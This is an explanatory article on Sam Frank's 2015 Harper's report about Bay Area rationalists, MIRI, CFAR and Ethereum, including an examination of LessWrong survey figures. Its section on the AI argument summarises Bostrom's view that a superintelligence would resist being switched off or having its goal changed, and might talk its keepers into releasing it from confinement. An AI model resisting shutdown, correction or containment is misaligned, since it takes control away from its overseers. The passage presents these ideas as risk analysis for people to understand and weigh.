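# Sam Frank's "Come With Us If You Want to Live": a 2015 Harper's report on rationalists and AI risk

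## The essay, its author and the people it describes

Sam Frank's *Come With Us If You Want to Live* is a first-person magazine report about the rationalist community of the San Francisco Bay Area. Its members gathered around the website LessWrong to improve their reasoning, and many feared that advanced artificial intelligence could end humanity. Harper's Magazine, an American monthly, published the report of about 8,500 words on pages 26 to 36 of its January 2015 issue. The title adapts a line from the film *The Terminator*. Frank did not write the cover line, "Power and Paranoia in Silicon Valley", or the subtitle, "Among the apocalyptic libertarians of Silicon Valley". His subject is also wider than the subtitle, since he begins and ends with Ethereum, a then-unreleased blockchain platform for contracts that run as code.

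Frank came to the subject from a literary magazine rather than the technology press. Harper's identified him as a senior editor of Triple Canopy, a nonprofit magazine in New York that has published digital art and literature since 2007. Triple Canopy's undated *Contributors* page lists him as a contributing editor, so he probably held the two titles at different times. His work there includes *Happy Moscow*, a digital project that the magazine tagged as fiction, and *The Document*, a reprint from the *Review of Contemporary Fiction*.

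Frank also came to the subject from the left. He calls himself a "democratic-socialist introvert" who went to socialist summer camp and once spent months writing utopian fiction. On 1 October 2011 he joined a march of Occupy Wall Street, the protest movement then camping in a park in Lower Manhattan, and was handcuffed on the Brooklyn Bridge three hours later. Some months later he found the blog of Blake Masters, a Stanford law student who was posting rough transcripts of the investor Peter Thiel's lectures on start-ups. The blog linked to LessWrong. Frank therefore reached the rationalists through Thiel's libertarianism, which repelled and fascinated him, and only later through their ideas about AI. A reporter who had started from the AI research might have drawn the group's boundaries differently.

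### LessWrong, MIRI and CFAR

Eliezer Yudkowsky connects most of the institutions in the report. He left school before high school and taught himself evolutionary psychology and cognitive science. In 2000, at twenty, he started the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Frank mentions the support of a few people Yudkowsky had met at the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology think tank; EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* entry lists Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins as co-founders. By Frank's account, Yudkowsky was at first in a hurry to reach the singularity, the point at which machines take over technological development from people, and believed he could bring it forward by twenty years.

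In 2006 Yudkowsky began a long series of blog posts on cognitive biases, self-improvement, quantum mechanics and other subjects. They became the "Sequences" of LessWrong, the group blog and forum he started in 2009. A year later he began *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMoR), serial fan fiction in which Harry is a scientist as well as a magician. When Frank wrote, it was unfinished but already ran to a few thousand printed pages and had brought many readers to LessWrong. Frank describes the blog posts as a funnel that led lay readers towards Yudkowsky's theory of AI. This description need not be hostile, since a history of the institute on Longterm Wiki also lists the posts among Yudkowsky's "field-building efforts".

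The Singularity Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in January 2013. MIRI (2013) explained that Singularity University, a separate organisation, had just acquired the institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and that the two had agreed to end the confusion between their names. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* places MIRI's turn away from public outreach and towards mathematics in the same year. In March 2013, MIRI (2013) described what it had come to regard as its first research workshop, a week on logic, probability and reflection in November 2012. The four participants were Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano of UC Berkeley, and Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász of Google. When Frank visited in July 2013, the institute was therefore small and only months into its new programme, though its annual revenue had passed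 $1 million for the first time in 2012.

Frank calls the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) "an associated program" of MIRI. While MIRI worked on AI, CFAR ran long-weekend workshops meant to help people reason better and act on their conclusions. The link was partly practical, since Yudkowsky believed that safe AI would need a group of unusually rational mathematicians, philosophers and programmers. Julia Galef, one of CFAR's founders, was its president, and Anna Salamon was its executive director.

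Michael Vassar, Frank's guide for much of the report, no longer held a post at MIRI. He had been its president until early 2012, when he left to found MetaMed, a company that sold personalised reviews of the medical literature for $25,000 and up. His partner was Jaan Tallinn, known for Skype and Kazaa, and some of his staff had learned to argue on LessWrong. Luke Muehlhauser, who was MIRI's executive director from 2011 to 2015 according to Timelines Wiki, does not appear in Frank's report. Vassar's grander statements carry less weight as evidence of MIRI's views because he was a friend and former head of the institute rather than the person running it.

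Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and invested early in Facebook, funded several of the people and groups in the essay. He met Yudkowsky at a Foresight Institute dinner in 2005, and Yudkowsky invited him to speak at the first Singularity Summit. Frank reports that Thiel put $500,000 into MetaMed and funded Leverage Research, a nonprofit whose founder taught a class at the CFAR workshop. The Thiel Fellowship paid young people $100,000, and one workshop participant had taken the money to leave college and start a company.

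Vitalik Buterin, the nineteen-year-old inventor of Ethereum, was less closely connected to the rationalists. He had left the University of Waterloo in Canada early in 2013 to write code full-time, and he hoped that Ethereum would support distributed autonomous organizations (DAOs), in which code carries out the rules instead of managers. He was not on the staff of MIRI or CFAR, but he had read the Sequences and HPMoR. In the months after Frank interviewed him, he received a Thiel Fellowship, and a presale of Ethereum's currency raised nearly $20 million. His reading and funding do tie him to the rationalists, but they don't make Ethereum a rationalist project.

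### The argument about AI

The fear Frank encountered in Berkeley is the conclusion of an argument with several steps, and a reader can accept some and reject others. Much of the argument was in print a decade earlier. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills. He pointed out that such a system could design better hardware for itself and improve its own source code, so one superintelligence would lead to a more advanced one. He also thought it much harder to get from the machines of 2003 to human level than from human level to superintelligence, a step that might take days rather than years.

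This rapid climb is the intelligence explosion, which Yudkowsky calls "foom". Whether it would happen depends on how much further improvement each improvement produces. Suppose every round of self-improvement yields 1.5 times the gain of the round before. After ten rounds the total gain is about 113 times the first one, and it keeps growing. If each round instead yields half the gain of the last, the total never reaches twice the first gain. Real systems would not follow such a simple rule, and nobody had measured the ratio at the time of Frank's visit. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky, the idea's leading advocate, treated these "returns on cognitive reinvestment" as a set of open questions that had received little attention.

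The argument that a very capable AI could be dangerous depends on the claim that intelligence does not bring good aims with it. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called this the orthogonality thesis: how intelligent a system is puts almost no limit on what it might ultimately want. His standard illustration, from the 2003 paper, is a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips. Because a well-meaning team made a mistake in designing its goals, it turns first the earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories, without hating anyone. Frank's retelling adds the atoms of human bodies to the raw material, and he correctly concludes that indifference to humanity would be enough to make an AI dangerous.

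Bostrom expected the first superintelligence to be powerful enough to thwart any attempt to switch it off or otherwise block its top goal. It would also resist having that goal changed, because a machine built to make paperclips would make fewer of them if it pursued something else. Confinement might fail too, since a system that could communicate only by text might persuade its keepers to let it out. He cites thin evidence for this last point, a 2002 web page on which Yudkowsky described an "AI box" experiment.

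The proposed remedy was to get an AI's goals right before its intelligence began to climb. Yudkowsky called this friendly AI, and *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) used the term for a mind designed to be benevolent. The AI's resistance to changing its goals then becomes an advantage, because an AI that truly cares about people has no reason to turn itself into one that doesn't. But Bostrom limited this reasoning to systems with a definite goal structure and one clearly identified top goal, and he doubted that human beings have such a thing. The paperclip maker meets this condition because it is defined as having one goal. Both the paperclip scenario and the proposed remedy would apply less well to an AI with a jumble of competing drives. That an AI would have a single top goal is probably the most important assumption for a newcomer to notice.

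MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013) argued that the main problem was that nobody knew how to build a self-modifying AI with "known, stable preferences", rather than that bad people would build one. The institute therefore wanted research more than it wanted to stop particular developers. The people who worried most about the technology often also hoped for the most from it. In 2003 Bostrom had gone further than the institute, judging that the overall risk would be lowest if people built a superintelligence as soon as possible, "with great care", because it could help with other threats, such as weapons made with advanced nanotechnology.

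Frank noted that MIRI's mission depended on two claims on which AI researchers did not agree. The first was that an intelligence explosion was possible, as opposed to a spread of weaker and more limited systems. The second was that a team of rationalists would be the best defence against such an explosion. He attributed much of MIRI's support to Yudkowsky's gifts as a writer, but observed that concern about AI had spread well beyond LessWrong by the summer of 2014, when Elon Musk read Bostrom's new book, *Superintelligence*, and tweeted his alarm.

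### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004) proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) in a paper of the same name. CEV was his answer only to the question of what a friendly AI should be told to want, assuming the engineering worked. He separated this from two other questions: how to keep a goal fixed while an AI rewrites itself, and how to specify any goal that doesn't wipe out humanity by accident. He considered the last of the three the hardest. An AI trained to make humans smile, for example, might cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

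He explained "volition" with two boxes. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition is box B, which he would choose if he knew the facts. CEV extends the idea to everyone. The AI would work out "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we want to be, and had grown up further together. It would then act where those extrapolated wishes agree.

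Agreement here is not a majority vote. A weak and confused preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. Yudkowsky used three rough measures to decide how far to trust an extrapolation:

- *Spread* is how unpredictable the result is.
- *Muddle* is how far a person's wishes contradict each other.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.

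High values on any of them weaken the case for acting, and they weaken "do this" much faster than "don't do that". If humanity's distant future selves would probably prize cheesecake for reasons nobody today can understand, the AI should not fill the world with cheesecake, but it should probably stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes.

Frank called CEV "some kind of Whiggish Pangloss machine", meaning that it takes moral progress for granted, and he asked whether even one person's volition could cohere, let alone humanity's. The charge is only partly fair, because Yudkowsky placed little trust in instructions from far-off selves. The question about coherence is a good one. Yudkowsky had specified that if volitions don't cohere, the AI must not guess but should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down, though this doesn't show that they would cohere. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent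 Extrapolated Volition* entry lists the possibility that human values may not converge among the idea's main problems, along with the great difficulty of programming it. The entry also says that Yudkowsky considered the proposal obsolete almost as soon as he had published it, which Frank doesn't mention.

### When Frank did his reporting

Frank gathered his material over about nine months and presents it out of order, opening with a scene from near the end of that period. He describes MIRI's offices from a single visit, and CFAR from one workshop and the party that followed.

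- **June 2013:** the Global Future 2045 congress at Lincoln Center in New York, a gathering on "cybernetic immortality", where Frank met Vassar.
- **July 2013:** MIRI's offices in Berkeley, where he interviewed Yudkowsky, and from the next day a CFAR workshop at a nearby inn.
- **January 2014:** the "Day of the Idealist", a self-improvement and networking event at a mansion in Atherton, in Silicon Valley.
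- **February 2014:** an Ethereum meetup in Manhattan.
- **March 2014:** an interview with Buterin at Harvard, after Buterin had spoken at a conference on payment systems.

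## What Frank observed and what he concluded

### From Lincoln Center to the workshop

Frank found his way into the community through Michael Vassar, who started talking to him beside a coffee urn at the Global Future 2045 congress. Frank had just walked out of a session. Vassar asked what he thought of the talk, supplied an answer ("Disorganized, wasn't it?") and moved on to a theory of everything. Frank backed away and went home, but sought him out the next morning. Vassar told him that several countdowns were running at once. Postmodern ideas were undermining civilisation, modern ones were destroying the environment or leading to nuclear war, and a civilisation that learned to criticise itself fully would build an AI it couldn't control. He also said that for MetaMed, his medical research company, saving lives mattered less than signalling that reason works. Frank had never heard anyone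 talk like this, which is probably why Vassar, rather than a working MIRI researcher, became his guide.

A month later Frank visited MIRI's offices wearing a T-shirt from a number-theory camp he had attended at fifteen. It was printed with a summary of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Yudkowsky asked whether the shirt accurately reflected Frank's abilities, then talked mathematics at him for eight minutes. Frank names the subjects, probability and game theory, but gives none of the content. He does quote the long-term aim, which was to solve the problems of a stable, self-improving and beneficial AI, "and then you want to build one".

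As they got up to leave, Yudkowsky suggested that Frank turn his recorder back on. He said the rationalists were continuing the Enlightenment: "This is the New Enlightenment." The old project was finished, he said, because "we actually have science now". Because he volunteered this for the record, it is good evidence of how he saw his movement's place in history. He left out the eighteenth-century Enlightenment's long quarrel about who should govern. Frank doesn't make this point, but it fits his later complaint about the rationalists and politics.

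The CFAR workshop began the next day. Most participants were in their twenties, and there were about three men for every woman. They included software engineers, mathematicians, a scientist who studied soot and an atheist who had become a Catholic. Classes took up about six hours a day. Julia Galef, CFAR's president, told participants that they were "running rationality on human hardware", so they should hope to become somewhat more reflective and better at updating their beliefs, but not perfectly rational. Other sessions covered habits, motivation and delegating tasks to one's future self. The teachers often cited Daniel Kahneman, the Nobel Prize-winning psychologist who studied biases in human judgement.

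Geoff Anders, the founder of Leverage Research, taught a class on goal factoring. A person lists their goals and traces each one to the motives behind it, until they reach "intrinsic goods", which they want for their own sake. Someone who runs every morning might discover that they want health and an hour alone, and that running is only one way to get them. Mapping all of one's goals this way takes many tens of hours. Anders based the technique on Connection Theory, his own model of human psychology. Leverage's master plan led from that theory, in nearly 300 steps, to "We have an optimal world".

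On Saturday night, Anders left early to supervise an experiment in which some Leverage staff slept three hours a night and took three twenty-minute naps a day. Frank writes that Anders, already on such a schedule, could work 105 hours a week. That is fifteen of his twenty waking hours each day, and Frank gives no source for the figure. Leverage was separate from CFAR, so its plan is poor evidence of what CFAR taught, and Galef's stated aims were much more modest.

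Andrew Critch, a co-founder of CFAR, was in tears as he closed the workshop. He asked the participants to remember when they had first wondered how their own minds worked, and to think of the many people in history who had wondered the same thing but could do nothing about it. He also asked them to keep in touch by email. At the party that night, one of Frank's roommates, a Google scientist who worked on neural networks, called the others "the nicest people you'd ever meet", but doubted that effective, rational people would be there.

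Frank found the workshop insular and "witheringly focused on productivity", but he also saw a real interest in new ideas, particularly testable ones, and "joy in meeting peers after years of isolation". One participant had put a note on the wall about no longer being alone. Company may have attracted some participants more than any argument about AI did.

### Vassar's forecast

Later that night, in Vassar's car, Frank asked whether the rationalists were really going to save the world, and from what. Vassar answered that a certain set of skills had died out in all but about one person in three thousand, which would have been roughly 100,000 people in the United States in 2013. He gave no basis for the ratio, and the only skills he named were argument and reason.

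He then predicted a "fairly predictable, fairly total cultural transition" between 2020 and 2035 or so. He expected that everyone older would eventually be too old, too bankrupt and too far behind in technology to stay in charge, and that the old institutions would either break down or change hands. Power would pass to people who had none at the time. He seems to have included the Occupy protesters among them, although he thought they had "no goals, no theory of how the world is". He wanted the rationalists to lead the way so that the people who took over would value argument and reason.

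Vassar's forecast is hard to check even though it has dates, because he didn't say what would count as a total transition, and older people hand over power to younger ones in any fifteen-year period. He also didn't mention AI in it.

Frank gently pressed Vassar on his elitism. Vassar took this as a point about appeal, and agreed it was unfortunate that the people who still had these skills were so unappealing to everyone else. Frank writes that he had meant something different, "rationalism as itself a failure of the imagination". This is his deepest objection to the movement, but he doesn't record putting it to Vassar in those words, and nobody in the report answers it.

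### Atherton and Harvard

By the time Frank returned to California in January 2014, the politics of the technology industry had become more explicit. During the federal government shutdown of October 2013, the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya said that the stock market would fall if companies shut down, but that a government shutdown "just doesn't matter". Balaji Srinivasan, a co-founder of a genetics start-up, wrote that people who met online could eventually form new nations. Frank uses both men to describe the world around the rationalists, though he doesn't present either as a rationalist.

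The Day of the Idealist, held in a mansion in Atherton, brought together start-up founders, singularitarians and at least one LessWrong member who worked for Thiel's investment firm. The organisers had them set "mega goals" for the year. Frank compares the event to the CFAR workshop "without the rigor" and writes that "Everyone was a capitalist; everyone was postpolitical." By "postpolitical" he means that they treated social problems as matters for engineers or markets and avoided political conflict. He argued with a man in a Tesla jacket who said that nobody has a right to housing and that programmers are the people who matter. These are fairly fierce political opinions, so "postpolitical" describes how the man saw himself more accurately than it describes what he said.

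A friend told Frank about a discussion in Atherton in which someone suggested that employers hire prostitutes for mathematicians, to save them time in bars. When she called this sexist, a man replied that mathematicians are male. Frank also talked to Andrés Gómez Emilsson, the head of the Stanford Transhumanist Association, who wanted to end the suffering of prey animals by redesigning predators or whole ecosystems. Asked about hubris, Emilsson answered that food chains are less complex than quantum systems.

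In March Frank went to Harvard and met Vitalik Buterin, a programmer who was still building the thing he talked about. Buterin had visited Occupy Toronto and sympathised with the protesters, but thought they lacked the infrastructure to get what they wanted. Vassar had faulted Occupy for having no theory. Buterin's criticism was more useful to Frank, who had kept going back to the New York camp until the police cleared it.

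### How the narrator works

Frank appears in every scene and conveys much of his judgement through his reactions. He tells his own story first. Occupy had made him feel, for the first time as an adult, that ordinary people could work out "how to be wholly democratic". After his arrest he spent part of the night in a cell with other protesters, pretending to sleep while he listened to them, and decided that three quarters of their ideas were "bullshit" and one quarter were not. He listens to the technologists in much the same way. He found Thiel's rhetoric "repellent" but took up CrossFit, the exercise programme that Thiel's student Blake Masters followed. He hated the first pages of HPMoR and later swiped through it thousands of times on his Kindle, though he called it an "unending, self-satisfied parable".

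In *Call Them Rationalists*, befriendjamin, a fiction writer at a residency in Berkeley, argues that Frank's confessions about Occupy and the mathematics T-shirt win the reader's trust by placing him halfway between the reader and the rationalists. As the people he meets grow stranger, his reactions become the reader's only measure of what is normal. His physical descriptions add to this effect. Vassar's jacket is too big and his eyelid twitches, while Yudkowsky grimaces as he thinks. befriendjamin suspects that Frank is making fun of the rationalists, and readers on LessWrong raised similar objections.

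That reading is largely right, though a little too simple. Frank also makes fun of himself, and he writes "we" when he calls the workshop participants "nerdy and unperfected". Strangeness also seems to have attracted him at times, as well as amused him. He complained that LessWrong was "written as if for aliens", but according to the show notes of Other Life, a podcast that later interviewed him, he was an early buyer of Ethereum because Buterin "looked like an alien". The notes don't date the purchase, so it is unclear whether he had a financial interest in Ethereum when he wrote about it.

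The article's opening and closing jokes both come from *The Terminator*. At the Ethereum meetup, a young man asks how much "Skynet risk" there is, referring to the machine intelligence that turns on humanity in the film. Jonathan Mohan, a volunteer for the project, suggests adding the line "If Skynet then exit" to the code. At Harvard, Buterin calls Skynet "a fun joke" and puts on mirrored sunglasses for a photograph. Frank reads the films as an allegory of "collective human agency" in a world where people can no longer simply smash the machines. This reading suits his interest in who controls technology better than it suits the argument about AI, because he ends with Skynet after explaining halfway through that an AI could be dangerous without Skynet's malice.

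Frank's first-person report is strong evidence of what people said and how they said it, especially since he recorded at least some of the conversations. It is also good evidence of mood, such as the relief of lonely people at finding one another. It doesn't show how common any of this was. Frank met Vassar by chance and came across the Atherton event in his Facebook feed. He gives Vassar far more room than Galef or Anna Salamon, who were running an organisation at the time, and his report would probably have been quieter if his guide had been. The 2013 survey of LessWrong readers that Frank quotes is a better source on the community as a whole.

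### Frank on AI risk

Frank covers the intelligence explosion, the paperclip maker, friendly AI and the doubts about them in about 300 of the article's 8,500 words. His summary is accurate for its length. He then notes that experts don't agree about an intelligence explosion, or about whether rationalists are the best defence against one. He attributes the support for MIRI to Yudkowsky's rhetoric "as much as to any technical skill", but readers can't weigh the rhetoric against the skill because the article leaves out the eight minutes of mathematics.

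The remark about rhetoric explains why people believed the argument, not whether it is true. Bayes's theorem, the rule for updating beliefs that the rationalists prized, can show how much this explanation matters. Suppose a reader gives the argument a 20% chance of being right before learning how many people it has convinced. With ordinary advocates, a sound argument might have had a 60% chance of winning this much support and an unsound one only 10%. Learning of the support should then raise the reader's estimate from 20% to 60%. But if the leading advocate writes so well that those chances are 90% and 80%, the estimate should rise only to about 22%.

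The numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. If Frank is right about Yudkowsky's gifts, the size of MIRI's following is little evidence about AI. It gives no reason to go below the original 20%, which was based on the argument itself. To lower that figure, Frank would have had to dispute a step in the argument, for example by arguing that each round of self-improvement would yield less than the one before.

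The lack of expert agreement matters more, because it is a reason not to treat either claim as settled. But Frank names no researcher on either side and cites no poll. His roommate from Google worked on neural networks and might have had a view, but Frank quotes him only on the participants. The two disputed claims are also independent. An intelligence explosion could be coming even if rationalists are the wrong people to prevent it, which would be a worse situation than the one MIRI describes.

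The one probability Frank quotes from the workshop came from a graduate student he had seen at MIRI, who gave only about a 30% chance of making it through another century without an intelligence explosion. The other 70% includes explosions that turn out well, and perhaps other catastrophes that come first, so it is not the student's estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone. The student also admitted that part of his brain called the whole idea "crazy talk".

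### Elites, politics and Ethereum

Frank puts more of his own thinking into politics. He never sets his case out formally, but it amounts to something like this:

1. The people he met trust a small, gifted elite to bring about a better future.
2. They expect corporate capitalism to produce abundance if nobody restrains it.
3. They avoid politics, which is how everyone else might have a say.
4. Ethereum could let ordinary people organise themselves under rules that treat them as equals.
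5. It might therefore offer an alternative to rule by the elite.

Some of the people in the report support the first premise well. Vassar's figure of one person in three thousand is elitist, Leverage's plan called for more than 2,000 benevolent people to seek enough power to guide the world, and Thiel lectured on company founders as the world's saviours. Yudkowsky fits the premise less clearly. He wanted a select group to build friendly AI, but coherent extrapolated volition, his proposal for what such an AI should want, drew on the wishes of all humanity. CFAR sold training on the assumption that people can learn to reason better.

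The second premise is the weakest. Frank writes that Thiel, Vassar and Yudkowsky "take it on faith" that capitalism, left alone a little longer, will bring an age of plenty. In that age, as he describes it, software and drones make almost everything cheap, inequality grows but stops mattering, and companies such as Google and Facebook take over much of the work of government. He says this picture comes from technology publications and venture capitalists. He quotes nothing from Yudkowsky about capitalism, and Yudkowsky's central fear was that technological development, left to itself, would end in disaster. Vassar expected the old institutions to break down or change hands, which doesn't fit a forecast of steady corporate growth.

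There is more evidence about Thiel, though it concerns democracy more than abundance. Frank quotes Thiel's 2009 statement that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible. The Hedgehog Review (2017) interpreted Thiel's essay "The Education of a Libertarian" as a wish to escape from democracy, politics and "any common life". That reading is hostile but consistent with what Frank quotes. Frank's mistake was to attribute Thiel's politics to people who had taken his money or spent time with him.

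Frank witnessed the avoidance of politics directly. Almost everyone at the workshop found the subject "tribal and viscerally upsetting", and conversations soon went back to philosophy and mathematics. But people who dislike arguing about politics on a weekend course may still vote or hold firm opinions, so what he saw is evidence of how the group talked, but only weak evidence of what its members believed.

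Frank's hopes for Ethereum begin with a small mutual-aid society. Each member pays into a contract, which releases money when someone is injured or loses a job. If that works, the members might issue a currency in equal shares, then build a voting system and admit new people by vote. Frank wonders whether the factions at Occupy would have achieved more with such a tool. He writes only that the rules "can be made" egalitarian, which leaves open that they might not be.

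*Decentralized Autonomous Society*, the edited transcript of a public conversation between Buterin and Frank in New York in December 2014, includes Buterin's own account of this plan's difficulties. The main problem with an equal currency is proving that two accounts belong to two different people. If ten members have one share each and one of them secretly opens ninety more accounts, that person would hold 91 of the 100 shares and the same number of votes. Buterin also wasn't sure that such a currency would be worth enough to live on. It might need help from decentralised insurance and "traditional government programs", or another half century of technical progress.

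Buterin pointed out that a flood in New York would leave every member of a local mutual insurance scheme needing money at once, and he proposed spreading the membership over ten countries. That helps with floods but makes it harder to know whether a stranger abroad has lost a job, and somebody has to settle that question before a contract can pay out automatically. Frank worried that some people would opt in to schemes that bankrupted them. Buterin replied that this was an argument against any system that empowers people. That is true, but a public system such as Social Security doesn't require each person to pick a sound scheme.

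The technology did not inherently favour equality either. Mohan told the meetup that DAOs, organizations run by code, would start "merging and acquiring one another" in pursuit of profit, much as companies do. The best-known earlier experiment with cryptocurrency was Silk Road, an online drug market that used Bitcoin. Farrell recounts in *No Exit Opportunities* that its administrator, Ross Ulbricht, assigned his users readings from the libertarian Murray Rothbard and promised them an exit from ordinary politics. Buterin said the market came close to "pure cryptoanarchist ideology" in practice. He described himself to Frank as a libertarian and a cautious anarcho-capitalist, someone who would leave even the state's functions to markets. He wanted everyone to have "at least something" and liked the idea of a currency that gave each person on earth one unit a year, but he did not object to great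 wealth.

At Harvard, Frank told Buterin that it seemed naïve to believe that mathematics, perfect information and markets would solve the problem of politics. Buterin answered that the really naïve thing was to trust corruptible people and opaque institutions with concentrated power, and that it was better to write our values openly into code. He said that everything is a market on some level, and that cryptography gives people "much more freedom" in choosing the market's rules.

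This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks existing institutions are safe. But somebody still has to choose the rules, decide who counts as a member and change the code when it goes wrong, and people will disagree about all of this. Occupy's factions would have had to settle those disagreements before Ethereum could enforce anything for them. By December Buterin was making a smaller claim. He told Frank that new ways of running things rarely replace the old ones completely, and that democracy would survive in some form "for a very long time", partly because it protects better against really bad decisions.

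## The community's survey figures and its response

Midway through the account of his visit to MIRI, Frank quotes figures about LessWrong's readers. They come from the site's 2013 survey, which 1,636 volunteers filled in online over 40 days. The respondents' average age was 27.4, their average IQ was 138.2, and 88.8% of them were men. One in four had found the site through HPMoR. Respondents were also asked which catastrophe was most likely to kill at least 90% of humanity before 2100, and unfriendly AI came third, after an engineered pandemic and environmental collapse.

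Frank copied these numbers correctly, but some need more explanation than he gave. Only 233 people, or 14.2%, chose unfriendly AI. Because each respondent picked a single catastrophe, the figure doesn't show how many of the others also feared AI, or how likely any respondent thought an AI catastrophe was. Frank also made a small mistake in presenting the full list as descending, since economic or political collapse (175 votes) should have come before a natural pandemic (145).

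The IQ figure comes from the 506 people who gave one. The survey's organisers checked it by looking at 101 respondents who had taken a reputable test after the age of 15, and this group averaged 139. That makes widespread exaggeration less likely, but it doesn't cover the 1,130 people who gave no figure. If they averaged 125, for example, the average for all respondents would be about 129. In the previous year's survey, respondents' own figures had also averaged 139, while those who took a free online test averaged 126. The respondents' average IQ was probably well above the general average of 100, but how far above is less certain than "138.2" suggests.

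### The politics Frank left out

The survey had two questions about politics, one with five broad labels and a longer one with more specific labels and room to write in others. Frank quoted only from the longer question. He reported 42 futarchists, who would let prediction markets choose policies, and 40 reactionaries, whom he described in about fifty words covering fascism, monarchism and rule by a gold-seeking alien named Fnargl. The reactionaries made up 2.4% of the respondents. Frank did not mention the 206 progressives, 154 social democrats, 142 left-libertarians and 135 socialists in the same results.

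He also left out the answers to the broad question, which were similar in the surveys before and after:

| Answer | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 36.0% | 35.5% | 27.7% |
| Socialist ("Social Democratic" in 2014) | 27.5% | 30.7% | 38.9% |
| Libertarian | 30.3% | 26.7% | 25.2% |
| Conservative | 3.0% | 3.9% | 4.5% |

The apparent swing from liberal to socialist in 2014 was mostly due to a change in wording. The organisers renamed the "Socialist" option "Social Democratic" without changing its description, and by their account this moved about eight percentage points from liberal to the renamed option. In all three years the two groups together made up roughly two thirds of respondents, and libertarians made up about 25% to 30%.

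Frank wrote about the survey's 82 futarchists and reactionaries but left out its 1,082 liberals and socialists, so his readers will come away with the wrong idea of the respondents. A reporter may reasonably write about unusual groups, and the futarchists had a real connection to the story because Robin Hanson, the economist who proposed futarchy, had once shared a blog with Yudkowsky. But the omission is odder because Frank was a democratic socialist himself, and almost a third of those surveyed chose the label "Socialist".

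The respondents also did not, on average, want capitalism left alone. On a scale from 1 (not at all favourable) to 5 (very favourable), their average rating was 3.8 for a basic income, 3.2 for the minimum wage and 3.1 for taxes. They rated immigration 4.1.

However, the survey is a limited check on Frank's account because it mostly reached people he would never have met. About half of the respondents read the site without posting on it. Four in five had no contact with the community in person, only 55% were American, and just 105 respondents (6.4%) had attended a full CFAR workshop. Women made up 9.8% of respondents but about a quarter of the people at Frank's workshop, which suggests that the two groups differed in other ways too. Support for MIRI and CFAR was also narrower than the essay might suggest. At least three quarters of those who answered the donation question had given to neither.

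A survey of readers also cannot show what their leaders believed. Yudkowsky, Vassar and a handful of others could have been libertarians without noticeably changing the percentages. The figures show that "libertarian" was a poor description of the LessWrong readers who answered the survey, but not whether it was a fair description of the people Frank interviewed.

### "Libertarian" or "postpolitical"

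Most readers encountered the word "libertarians" in the subtitle, which Frank didn't write. In the essay, he applies it to Thiel, Blake Masters and Buterin, and says that many reactionaries used to be libertarians. He doesn't apply it to MIRI, CFAR, Yudkowsky or Vassar, although he attributes a faith in unchecked capitalism to Yudkowsky and Vassar.

Late in 2014, the pseudonymous writer gwern posted long excerpts from the essay on LessWrong, where they drew 154 comments. A few people wrote many of these, so the discussion is not a representative sample of the community's views. It is more useful for its arguments, several of which concern this label.

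One commenter was uneasy about the site being classified as libertarian and asked whether the community should do more to publicise its survey results. An anonymous commenter argued that this wouldn't help, because readers of a magazine like Harper's think of liberalism as normal and libertarianism as strange, so a journalist will notice the libertarians even if they are a minority. As evidence, the commenter pointed out that no journalist had yet remarked on the near absence of ordinary conservatives, whom the commenter put at half of the American population. Another commenter, SilentCal, mostly agreed but thought that many readers would still be surprised by the figures and would change their minds a little.

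The anonymous argument explains why the label stuck but doesn't show that it was accurate. A community can have more libertarians than the general public without being a libertarian movement. Rob Bensinger made a similar point about baselines when he joked that one could consistently call the community disproportionately libertarian, or disproportionately straight and cisgender, but not both. Compared with the public, LessWrong had more libertarians but fewer straight people. Another commenter, devi, had complained that Frank's list ("78.7 percent were straight, 1.5 percent transgender") made the readership sound uniform when it was more diverse than the population in both respects.

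A commenter called gothgirl420666 suggested that the leaders might be more libertarian than the members, and thought that both Yudkowsky and Vassar seemed to be. If so, the subtitle would be partly right. But the commenter offered this as an impression, and the discussion soon turned to the politics of the blogger Scott Alexander, whom one person called a liberal and another a left-libertarian.

ChristianKl, who defended Frank at greater length than most, thought the complaint missed the point. He read "post-political" as Frank's main label for LessWrong and considered it fair for a site with the slogan "politics is the mindkiller". He argued that most of the liberals and socialists in the survey did nothing politically important, whereas Thiel was a global player. If the community wanted a reputation for liberalism or socialism, he argued, it would need members who did something notable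 as liberals or socialists.

This defence of Frank is better than the subtitle deserves, but it stretches what he wrote. Frank used "postpolitical" to describe the start-up founders and singularitarians at the mansion in Atherton. He said only that almost everyone at the CFAR workshop found politics upsetting. The survey also gives some reason to doubt that the word suits LessWrong's readers. When asked about voting, 936 respondents answered yes and 450 answered no. Their opinions also clustered in familiar ways. Views on taxes and the minimum wage correlated at 0.65, and views on feminism and social justice at 0.62, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A group that judged every issue separately would probably show weaker links. The organisers, who had hoped for better, commented that "We are doing terribly at avoiding Blue/Green politics", using the site's shorthand for tribal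 loyalty.

So most respondents seem to have had fairly ordinary left-of-centre politics and to have kept them out of the conversation. At the workshop, Frank could see that people didn't discuss politics, but he would have needed the survey to learn their views.

### Mockery and accuracy

The harshest criticism in the discussion was about tone. Kawoomba argued that Frank's asides would stay with readers longer than his brief summaries of the arguments. Readers would remember "something about a guy who can't control his face", have a laugh and move on. Kawoomba especially objected to the scene where Frank's roommate asks whether effective, rational people would be at the workshop. Frank follows the question with "I walked outside for air", so the doubt goes unanswered and sounds like his own verdict.

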